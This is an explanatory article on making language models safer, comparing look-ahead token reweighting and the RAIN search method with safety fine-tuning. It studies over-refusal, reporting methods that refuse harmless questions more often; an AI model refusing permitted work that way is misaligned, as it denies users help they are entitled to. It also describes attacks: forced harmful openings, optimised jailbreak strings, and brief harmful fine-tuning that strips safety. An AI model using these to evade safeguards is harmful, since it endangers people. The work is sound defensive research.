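# Making language models safer at generation time: look-ahead token reweighting compared with fine-tuning

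## How a language model chooses its words, and where safety can be added

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Because it learns from a very large sample of human writing, it can explain how to break into a house as fluently as how to make soup. Developers can try to prevent harmful text in two ways. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further, changing the numbers inside it so that harmful text becomes less likely. Generation-time methods leave the model unchanged and alter how software picks each token from the model's predictions. Look-ahead token reweighting is a generation-time method. Before choosing a token, the system estimates how safe the text after each candidate would be, then raises the probability of candidates that lead to safer text.

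### From a prefix to a response

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model in the example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of which get probabilities close to zero. Software then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities. If it draws "all", it appends that token and runs the network again on the longer text, which produces a new list in which "the" has the highest probability, 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The text that goes into the network at each step is called the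 prefix, and it consists of the prompt and any response generated so far.

The network outputs a list of probabilities, and a separate step, decoding, picks a token from it. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many ways to do this. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p. With p at 0.9, "that" would drop out of the example above and the other three tokens would share its 0.08. These rules don't take harm into account, but they all change what a model writes without changing the model. Generation-time safety methods also work at this step.

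### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Ordinary generation never goes back to change a token, and every later prediction depends on the tokens already chosen. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) points out that one inappropriate token can therefore spoil what comes after, and presents a search method that can back up and revise.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how strong this pull is. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Meta model with no safety training, and GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the responses harmful. When they forced the same model to open each response with "I cannot", without changing its weights, the harmful share fell to 16.4%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", it fell to 2.1%. Conversely, when they made safety-trained models start with the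 opening tokens of a harmful answer, the harmful share rose from near zero to over 50% as the forced opening grew longer.

The explanation is mostly statistical. In human writing, the start of a refusal is usually followed by the rest of a refusal, and step one of a set of instructions by step two. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) paired each of 256 harmful instructions with a refusal and a harmful answer, then measured the probability that two base models (Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) gave to the actual next token at each position. For both refusals and harmful answers, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions and stayed high. It did not reach the values close to 1 that their theory assumes, but they note that around 0.5 is already high for one exact token when many other wordings could continue the same thought.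 A model therefore has a strong tendency to continue a response as it began, but it can still switch between refusing and complying partway through.

The early tokens have the most influence on where a response goes but give the least information about it, which makes it difficult to intervene.

### Changing the weights or changing the choice

Training sets the network's weights, the numbers inside it, and they stay fixed during generation. Jurafsky and Martin describe several rounds of training, beginning with pretraining on billions of words of running text. A later round, preference alignment, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. For a question about how to embezzle money, the better response is a refusal and the worse one begins by suggesting fake expense reports. Safety fine-tuning is any training after pretraining that aims to reduce harmful responses.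 Afterwards, the network itself gives different probabilities for the same prefix, and generating each response takes no more computation than before.

A generation-time method keeps the model's weights frozen and edits the list of probabilities it outputs. The model that supplies the list is called the reference model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give the usual motive, which is that fine-tuning is expensive and a developer may have to repeat it for each application or group of users, or whenever the safety requirements change. Generation-time methods replace a large training run with extra computation for every response.

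Other ways to steer a frozen model include adding instructions to the prompt and adjusting the network's internal activity while it runs. Wang and colleagues treat these separately from decoding. Token reweighting changes only the token probabilities. It can be combined with fine-tuning, since the reference model can already have had safety training.

### Reweighting three tokens

Suppose a user asks how to rob a bank, and the reference model has three candidates for the first token of its response: "To" with probability 0.6, "Robbing" with 0.3 and "I" with 0.1. Suppose also that the system has an estimate of how safe the response would turn out after each of them, on a scale from −1 (certainly harmful) to +1 (certainly harmless). Say −0.8 for "To", 0.6 for "Robbing" and 1.0 for "I". These numbers are invented, but the rule is the one that Chittepu and colleagues give for token-level methods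 in general:

new probability = old probability × exp(w × safety estimate) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function, w is a strength setting the developer chooses, and Z is the total that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

With w = 1, the exponential weights are 0.449 for "To", 1.822 for "Robbing" and 2.718 for "I". Multiplying each by the old probability gives 0.270, 0.547 and 0.272. These add up to about 1.088, and dividing by that total (renormalisation) yields 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The token that used to win six times in ten now wins one time in four. Other strengths give other results:

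| Strength w | "To" | "Robbing" | "I" | Average safety estimate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| 10 | under 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 2.04 |

The last column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the new probability times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and it is zero when nothing has changed. In the example, raising w from 0 to 1 increases the average safety estimate by 0.55 and the divergence by 0.27. Raising w from 3 to 10 increases the safety estimate by only another 0.19 and doubles the divergence.

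Divergence matters because the reference model's probabilities reflect everything it has learned about grammar, relevance and sense. At w = 1, the best possible safety score outweighs the worst by a factor of about 7, so a token to which the reference model gives a one-in-a-million chance stays negligible however safe it looks. At w = 10, the factor is nearly 500 million, so if every sensible candidate scored badly, a nonsensical one with a good score would outweigh them. Strong reweighting therefore relies on the safety estimate more than on the language model, and its results depend on how accurate that estimate is.

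### Looking ahead

The −0.8 for "To" comes from what usually follows it after a question about robbing banks. "To" is a common word that could just as well open "To be clear, I can't help with that". Judging tokens in isolation can therefore miss the danger in "To", and it can also wrongly flag "bomb", which appears in many refusals to explain how to build one.

Look-ahead means judging a candidate by the text likely to come after it. The most direct way is to generate several continuations and average their scores. For example, if the system writes ten short continuations of "To" and scores each one as harmful (−1) or harmless (+1), nine harmful and one harmless give an average of −0.8. Li and colleagues use this sort of averaging. In their illustration, the value of "Robbing is" is the mean of the scores for "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense", and a score of −1 for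 "To rob a bank" lowers the value of its opening, "To rob".

Trials take a lot of computation. Ten continuations for each of three candidates make thirty fragments of text, all to choose one token, and a response may run to hundreds of tokens. The alternative is a value function, a model trained to predict the finished response's score from the prefix alone. It replaces the trials with a single prediction, which can be wrong. No method gets the exact answer because, as Chittepu and colleagues note, that would require summing over every possible continuation. Practical systems differ largely in how they approximate it and how much computation that takes.

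### Scoring models and searching over whole responses

The scores come from trained models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good or helpful the response is. Developers typically train one on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Training on judgments of harm instead produces a cost model, whose number rises as the response gets more harmful. Keeping the two models separate makes the trade-off between helpfulness and harm explicit. Chittepu and colleagues subtract λ times the cost from the reward, so λ sets how much extra helpfulness is needed to offset one unit of harm. The combined score can then replace the safety estimate in the formula above.

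A system can also compare whole responses instead of adjusting individual tokens. Best-of-N sampling draws N complete responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no look-ahead because the scoring model evaluates only finished text, but it works only if at least one of the N responses is good. If 80% of a model's responses to a prompt are harmful, the chance that all N are harmful is 0.8 to the power N, which is 41% for four draws and about 3% for sixteen. If an attack raises the harmful share to 99%, all sixteen draws are harmful 85% of the time, and even a perfect scorer would then return a harmful response.

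Beam search extends several partial responses in parallel and keeps only the best few at each step. The classic version keeps the most probable ones. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that rank the partial responses by reward instead, but unfinished text is difficult to score.

### How researchers measure safety

Most results in this field are given as either an attack success rate or a harmlessness rate. The attack success rate is the percentage of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful response, so lower is safer. An adversarial prompt might contain a string of odd characters optimised to defeat refusals, and many researchers also count the forced openings described earlier as attacks. The harmlessness rate is the percentage of responses that a judge labels harmless, often for sensitive questions with no attack involved. Both rates are hard to interpret without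 knowing which prompts and which judge were used.

The judge is the weaker part. It can be a list of refusal phrases (any response without one counts as a success for the attacker), a classifier trained to spot unsafe text, a general-purpose language model with grading instructions, or a person. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama-2-7B-chat and half from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all produced under one attack. The attack success rate based on human labels was 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. Rates from the automated judges ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, in part because one flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The cutoff also changed the result, as the same set of 1-to-5 ratings gave a rate of 4.6% when a 3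 counted as harmful and 1.3% when only a 5 did. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they can't be treated as ground truth, but the spread among the automated judges doesn't depend on them.

Other audits have found the same problem. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports an agreement score of about 0.23 among seven safety judges, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covers 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers found 5,205 of them harmless, and other widely used judges did on average only slightly better than guessing. This is a hard test because it leaves out the plain refusals that nearly any judge gets right. But when most attacks fail, a modest number of false alarms can make up much of the reported success rate.

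Differences between scores from the same judge tend to be more reliable than the scores themselves. When Li and colleagues tested their search method on LLaMA-2 13B, ten human evaluators put the harmlessness rate at 96.6% with the search and 89.5% without it, while GPT-4 put it at 98.3% and 91.1%. GPT-4's rates were slightly higher, but the gain was about seven points in both cases. More caution is needed when a generation-time method uses a scoring model that resembles the judge. The method searches for text that its scorer rates as safe, so it will sometimes select text that the scorer has wrongly rated, and a similar judge would probably make the same mistakes.

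A safety measure needs to be paired with a measure of helpfulness, because a model that refuses every request would be perfectly harmless but useless. For its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports both the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and the rate of over-refusal on benign ones. Research papers more often have a judge rate helpfulness directly, but it is not clear that judges can separate helpfulness from harmlessness. Chittepu and colleagues had responses to 1,024 prompts scored for both. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.73 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.13 with a dedicated reward model and cost model. GPT-4o-mini seems to have rated something closer to overall quality both times.

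## What safety fine-tuning changes, and where it is weak

Safety fine-tuning and look-ahead reweighting have much the same mathematical goal, which is to make good responses more likely while staying close to the reference model. In practice, fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of a response far more than the rest, and later training on an unrelated task can partly undo its effects.

### Learning from examples and from preferences

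In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with good responses, including refusals of harmful requests. They then adjust the model's weights to make each token of those responses more probable given the tokens before it. The training data contains only responses to imitate and no examples labeled as bad.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses people's comparisons of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its usual stages. First, supervised fine-tuning produces the reference model. That model writes pairs of responses, people choose the one they prefer from each pair, and a reward model learns from their choices to score responses. The standard assumption is that the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that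 the person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Without a penalty, this last stage would push the model towards any text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract β times the KL divergence from the reference model. This keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately, and stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

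### The distribution that both approaches aim at

With a separate limit on harm, Chittepu and colleagues write the whole problem as follows:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

subject to: expected cost ≤ τ

Here "expected" means averaged over prompts and over the model's own responses, and τ is the amount of harm the developer will tolerate on average. The problem has an exact solution:

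new probability of a response = reference probability × exp((reward − λ × cost) ÷ β) ÷ Z

This is the rule from the bank-robbery example, applied to complete responses, with 1/β as the strength w. With λ fixed and the score defined as reward − λ × cost, any model's expected score minus its KL penalty equals β × log Z minus β times the divergence of its distribution from the solution. The first term is constant, and the second is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the solution is the best choice.

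Raising λ, the weight of the penalty on harm, lowers the solution's expected harm or leaves it unchanged, so a developer can search for the value at which expected harm just meets the limit. If the solution meets the limit without a penalty, λ is zero.

Reward-guided generation-time methods aim at this same distribution. Methods that compare complete responses can do so fairly directly, but a method that picks one token at a time needs the rule for a single token:

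new probability of a token ∝ old probability × average of exp(score ÷ β) over the reference model's possible continuations

The exact rule for look-ahead takes the exponential of each continuation's safety estimate and then averages the results, while the simpler rule averages the estimates first and then takes the exponential. Suppose again that nine in ten continuations of "To" score −1 and one scores +1, and that all continuations of "Robbing" and "I" also score either −1 or +1, with the same averages as before. At w = 3, the simpler rule cuts the probability of "To" from 0.60 to 0.01, while the exact rule cuts it to 0.15. The exact rule can choose "To" more often because it also reweights every later token, which steers the response towards the one harmless continuation.

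### Direct preference optimisation

Fine-tuning has its own difficulty with the solution, because computing Z means summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this, for the version without a cost limit, by rearranging the formula to give the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability ÷ reference probability) + β × log Z

People's choices depend only on the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to train the language model on the ranked pairs themselves, with no reward model. For each pair it minimises

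−log σ(β × (log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected one))

where a log-ratio is the logarithm of new probability over reference probability, and σ converts a number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each update raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one, with a larger step when the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. A version without that weighting made the model's text degenerate. DPO also needs no text generation during training, which makes it much simpler to run than reinforcement learning. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

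### Putting a limit on harm

A single preference ranking mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is literally more helpful than a refusal, but it is also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately and to label each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Annotators agreed with each other about 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single combined ranking. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that a cost of zero marks the border between safe and unsafe responses.

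Dai and colleagues limited the average cost across responses because they judged the ideal, a cost of zero or less for every response, too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. During training, the algorithm raises λ when the model is too harmful and lowers it when the model is safe enough, which leaves more room to improve helpfulness. The researchers also tried replacing the adjustable λ with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Extreme weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety, and moderate ones still did worse than λ.

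Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with little safety training. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had found by attacking the current model. Annotators labelled 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. But some test prompts came from the same attack rounds as the training prompts, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar attacks. Dai and colleagues also note that the process is expensive and covers only single-turn conversations.

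An average limit lets some harmful responses through as long as others are safe enough to compensate. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, went back to the strict version, in which every response must be safe. They set the reward of any unsafe response to minus infinity. Its exponential is then zero, so the ideal model never produces it. In practice this becomes a rule for editing the training pairs before running DPO:

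- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

An optional margin pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart during training, and in theory it leaves the ideal solution unchanged.

The guarantee covers the ideal solution, not the model that training produces. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a cost model rated about 97% of responses harmless, and GPT-4 rated 100% harmless. In a human evaluation where 1 is the best score, the trained model scored 0.943 for safety, compared with 0.932 for Safe RLHF, and both scored about 0.50 for helpfulness. The reference model scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness, so training improved safety but reduced rated helpfulness by nearly half, a loss that did not appear in the automated ratings.

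The strict rule also makes the model more cautious. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless questions, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. On the harmful prompts, 100% of SafeDPO's responses were harmless, compared with 84.5% of Safe RLHF's. When the only change was to remove pairs with an unsafe preferred response, 26.5% of responses were harmless, which suggests that the model needs training examples that mark unsafe text as worse.

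| Method | Training data | Scoring models needed | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses | None | None |
| RLHF | Ranked pairs | Reward model | None |
| DPO | Ranked pairs | None | None |
| Safe RLHF | Separate rankings for helpfulness and harm, plus safety labels | Reward model and cost model | Average cost |
| SafeDPO | Helpfulness rankings, plus safety labels | None | Every response, in the ideal solution |

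### Why safety training stays near the surface

All of these objectives score complete responses, but training can satisfy them by changing very little of each response. To find where the changes occur, Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate a harmful answer to each of their 330 harmful instructions. They fed these answers token by token to a safety-trained model and its base model, and computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each position. For both Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the rest much as the base model did.

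The safety-trained models usually refuse with the same few opening words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

Qi and colleagues explain this partly by the training data. People who write example responses don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, so once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. In an extreme case, training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, making the model look perfectly safe in ordinary tests, but leave the rest of the answer certain to follow if that token were supplied.

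Lyu and colleagues add an explanation based on how training works. The base model can already finish a refusal, so if it gives the next refusal token a probability of 0.95, training on that token hardly changes the weights. They prove that this happens in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO when later tokens are nearly certain. Real models are less certain than that, so the effect is probably a strong bias towards early tokens rather than a sharp cutoff.

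### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues tried to remedy this by supplying the missing data. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model on the refusal alone. The other half, they gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to continue with the refusal, even mid-sentence. They mixed in ordinary requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat's original answers to preserve its other behaviour.

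| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Forced harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

All four rows use the same 330 instructions. Helpfulness barely changed, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The largest gains came on forced openings, which closely resemble the new training examples. Optimised strings still worked about one time in five, so the fine-tuning generalises only partly. SAFFRON-1 later compared this fine-tuning with tree search at generation time.

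Protecting a longer stretch of the opening may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues found that a response can turn harmful even after a long and proper refusal, because the model tends to continue what it has started at any point in the response. They argue for training the model to recover wherever harmful text appears. Their first version of this training, which uses the worst of several randomly placed harmful passages, improved robustness to this kind of failure.

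Other 2026 training methods also change tokens later in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across three models, preference training in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as strongly as standard DPO overall, and 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100. It also made forced openings less effective. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for models that reason before answering, kept divergence from the base model high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. Divergence shows only that training changed the later tokens, so an attack test is needed to show whether the change helps.

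### A small set of tokens

Safety training also mostly affects a small part of the vocabulary. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the safety-trained and base versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on refusals of harmful questions. They picked out the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most on average. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

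They then raised the scores of these 50 tokens at every step of generation, enough to multiply a token's odds against the rest of the vocabulary by about 148. The attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while the same boost to 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. This is token reweighting without look-ahead. The test used only harmful prompts, though, and constantly boosting "I" and "cannot" would presumably spoil many ordinary answers. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the attack success rate only to 41.5%, so the model had other ways to avoid harmful answers.

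If so few tokens matter, training could target only those. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) made a "teacher" by adding a fixed refusal signal to a model's internal activity, which caused it to refuse everything. The ordinary model was then trained to match the teacher on only 50 safety tokens, using 100 harmful prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper reports that the average attack success rate over seven benchmarks fell from 4.59% to 1.48%, while general ability was essentially unchanged (68.90 before, 69.17 after). More than half of the improvement came from one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, where the rate fell from 19.32% to 7.27%. The average rate fell less for Llama models, from 5.26% to 4.06% for the 3-billion-parameter version and from 3.75% to 3.54% for the 8-billion one. Most of these starting rates were low because the benchmarks consist largely of direct requests, so the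 results are weak evidence about resistance to strong attacks.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before the final answer, which could give them time to detect a harmful request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that the models use this time less than one might expect. The study tested four open models of roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand benign ones. A simple classifier that read a model's internal state at the first thinking token could predict, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (50% is chance), whether the model would eventually refuse. The text of that token was almost useless for prediction.

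The researchers acknowledge that early predictability could just mean that most requests are easy to judge, so they cut the chains of thought short and generated several final answers from each cut. After the first 20% of the thinking, answers from the same cut nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Switching thinking on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for at least 70% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and benign prompts. Existing defences mostly made the models refuse both kinds of prompt more often.

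*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) supports the same conclusion for two older chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. When the components most useful for reasoning were disabled, performance on the reasoning task dropped while safety performance held up, which suggests that these models' refusals don't depend much on reasoning. The measurements came from classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, so they are indirect evidence about actual responses.

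Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, traced the problem to the start of generation. They studied reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained from Llama and Qwen bases. While processing a harmful prompt, these models showed internal signs of refusal similar to those of ordinary chat models from the same family, but these signs weakened sharply at the first generated token, usually something like "Okay". Forcing the 8-billion-parameter model to start with the word "Safety" cut the attack success rate on one benchmark from 37.4% to 4.5%.

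They next trained an artificial token, a list of 4,096 numbers, to be inserted at that point, and kept all other weights frozen. This reduced the rate to 2.2%. Optimised attack strings still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 62.0%. As a side effect, the error rate on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 13.2% to 37.2% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

### How later fine-tuning erodes safety

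Companies often fine-tune a safety-trained model again for their own tasks, and Qi and colleagues showed that this can quickly remove its safety. After six training steps on a set of 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the rate, to 23.4% for summarising dialogues from the SAMSum dataset, 15.4% for writing database queries, and only 3.3% for school mathematics problems. The Gemma model stayed below 3% on all three tasks, so the risk varies a lot with the model and the data.

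Their defence penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later ones. With this constraint, the rate after SAMSum training was 3.2%, with almost no loss in summary quality. After training on the harmful examples it was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the constraint. Wang and colleagues apply a similar constraint to their safety tokens at every position and leave the rest of the vocabulary unconstrained. With up to 10% harmful data in the training set, this kept attack success at 6% to 9% on one benchmark and 14% to 30% on another. Both defences suit a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but they can't stop someone who has the weights and chooses an ordinary training objective.

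*LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training data instead. In one version, each training prompt ends with the first six tokens of its answer. The model can copy those tokens from the prompt, so it predicts them well, and training should do little to change how it begins a response. A second version adds a fixed phrase, "Let's solve this problem.", to both the end of the prompt and the start of the answer, so the prompt reveals none of the real answer. Despite its name, the method uses no search or trial continuations, and the fine-tuned model generates text in the usual way.

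The tests of both versions used Llama-2-7B-Chat. After ordinary SAMSum training, the share of safe responses to harmful instructions fell from 99.4% to 69.1%. With the fixed phrase it was 96.7%, but training took 2.56% longer and summary quality dropped by about one point. The protection was much weaker under a jailbreak attack, where the original model responded safely 90.3% of the time, the ordinarily fine-tuned model 30.6%, and the model with the fixed phrase 56.7%.

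The same experiments included the first-five-tokens defence. After SAMSum training with this defence, only 69.7% of responses were safe, barely more than with no defence, whereas Qi and colleagues had found about 97% on the same base model and task. Differences in training settings or in the judge could explain the gap, but a developer can't assume that a published defence will work in a new setup without testing it.

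## RAIN: a model that searches ahead and judges its own drafts

RAIN, short for Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference, aims to make a frozen model safer without training data or a separate reward model. The model writes short trial continuations and judges whether each one is harmful. RAIN uses these judgments to choose what to try next and which text to keep. Li and colleagues released RAIN in 2023 and presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024. They tested it on the original LLaMA models and their relatives, which are now several generations old, so the measured gains are mainly of historical interest.

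RAIN rests on the hypothesis that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which kind of response to give. This fits the shallow effects of safety fine-tuning. If the hypothesis is right, a model shouldn't need new weights to give the right kind of response. Earlier research had also found that models can often recognise their own inappropriate output, and some teams had used these self-judgments to produce training data. RAIN instead uses them while the model is writing.

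### A tree of possible continuations

RAIN works with short runs of tokens, which Li and colleagues call token sets, instead of single tokens. The text fixed so far is the root of a tree. Each branch adds one token set, so a path down from the root spells out one possible continuation. For every token set, the system stores four things:

- the probability that the model gave it, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens
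- a value, which records how harmless the text that starts with it has looked so far
- a count of visits
- an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning

Two loops run, one inside the other. The inner loop explores the tree in rounds:

1. Start at the root and follow the most promising branch at each fork, until there is nothing further along the path.
2. Ask the model whether the text up to that point is harmful, and turn the answer into a score.
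3. Update the value and visit count of every token set on the path.
4. Sample several possible next token sets from the model and attach them to the end of the path.
5. Rewind to the root.

After enough rounds, the outer loop commits to the next token set and starts a new search from there. RAIN can rewind only text it hasn't yet committed to.

### Choosing which branch to try

At each fork, the system follows the branch with the highest priority:

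priority = v + c × p × √N ÷ (1 + n)

Here v is the branch's value, p its probability and n its number of visits. N is the total visits to all branches at that fork, and c sets the balance between the two terms. Li and colleagues used c = 2 in all their experiments. The rule comes from PUCT, an algorithm for choosing between options of uncertain value.

The first term favours branches that have scored well. The second gives a bonus to branches that have high probability under the model but few visits. Without this bonus, the search could keep following the first acceptable branch and miss a better one. If every branch kept a fixed share of the visits, the bonuses would shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so the scores have more influence as the search goes on. The length of the search therefore plays a similar role to the strength w in the exponential formula for token reweighting.

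### Asking the model for a score

The system scores the trial text by showing the model the conversation, including that text, and prompting it to judge whether the assistant's response is harmful. The model picks option A or B, and "harmless" scores +1 while "harmful" scores −1. Language models sometimes pick one label regardless of its meaning, so the system repeats the prompt with the meanings of A and B swapped and averages the two scores. A model that always picks A gets +1 once and −1 once, which averages to zero.

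This question alone sets the safety standard, so changing it gives RAIN a different goal. When Li and colleagues asked instead whether a film review was positive, the share of positive reviews written by LLaMA 7B rose from 62.1% to 82.1%. When they asked whether an answer was truthful, the share of truthful answers from LLaMA-2-chat 13B rose from 69.2% to 74.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly.

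### A small tree with numbers

This example uses the bank-robbery question again. The first fork has three token sets: "To rob" with probability 0.6, "Robbing is" with 0.3 and "I can't" with 0.1. The probabilities and scores are invented, and c is 2. The middle columns show each branch's priority at the start of the round.

| Round | "To rob" | "Robbing is" | "I can't" | Path followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
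| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "To rob" | −1 |
| 2 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | "Robbing is" | +1 |
| 3 | −0.15 | 1.42 | 0.28 | "Robbing is often planned" | 0 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.35 | "Robbing is a serious crime" | +1 |

In round 1, no branch has any visits, so all the priorities are zero and the system takes the most probable branch, "To rob". The model classifies it as harmful under both labellings, so it scores −1. In round 2, the priority of "To rob" is −1 + 2 × 0.6 × √1 ÷ 2 = −0.40, while that of "Robbing is" is 0 + 2 × 0.3 × √1 ÷ 1 = 0.60. The system takes "Robbing is", which scores +1, and adds two continuations to it: "often planned" with probability 0.5 and "a serious crime" with probability 0.4.

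"Robbing is" has the highest priority again in round 3, so the search moves to its continuations. Neither has been visited, so the system takes the more probable one, "often planned". The model answers "harmful" under one labelling and "harmless" under the other, which gives a score of 0. The value of "Robbing is" becomes the average of its two scores, 0.5. In round 4, "often planned" has a priority of 0.5 and "a serious crime" has 0.8, so the system tries "a serious crime". It scores +1, which raises the value of "Robbing is" to 0.67.

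"Robbing is" now has three visits and "To rob" has one. The search never tried "I can't", the safest opening, because the model gave it a low probability and an acceptable alternative turned up first. RAIN accepts text that is good enough, even when safer text is available.

### From visits to text

The search ends after a maximum number of rounds, or earlier if it has run a minimum number and the value of the most-visited branch has reached a threshold. The outer loop then picks the next token set. Li and colleagues describe two different rules for this choice.

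In their main text, each branch's share of the visits becomes its new probability, which is token reweighting applied to short runs of tokens. In the example, the probabilities change from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.25, 0.75 and 0, so a random draw would still pick "To rob" one time in four. The printed algorithm instead takes the most-visited branch, so it would always pick "Robbing is". That removes the remaining risk of "To rob", but also some of the variety in the model's responses. Li and colleagues don't say which rule produced their results.

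### Two shortcuts and an ablation

The example leaves out two features that make the search more efficient. One lets a score count towards similar branches at the same fork. The system compares the branches' embeddings, which come from Sentence-BERT, a separate model that the search needs alongside the language model. If the similarity s between two branches exceeds a threshold, the sibling's value changes as follows:

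new value = (v × n + γ × s × score) ÷ (n + γ × s)

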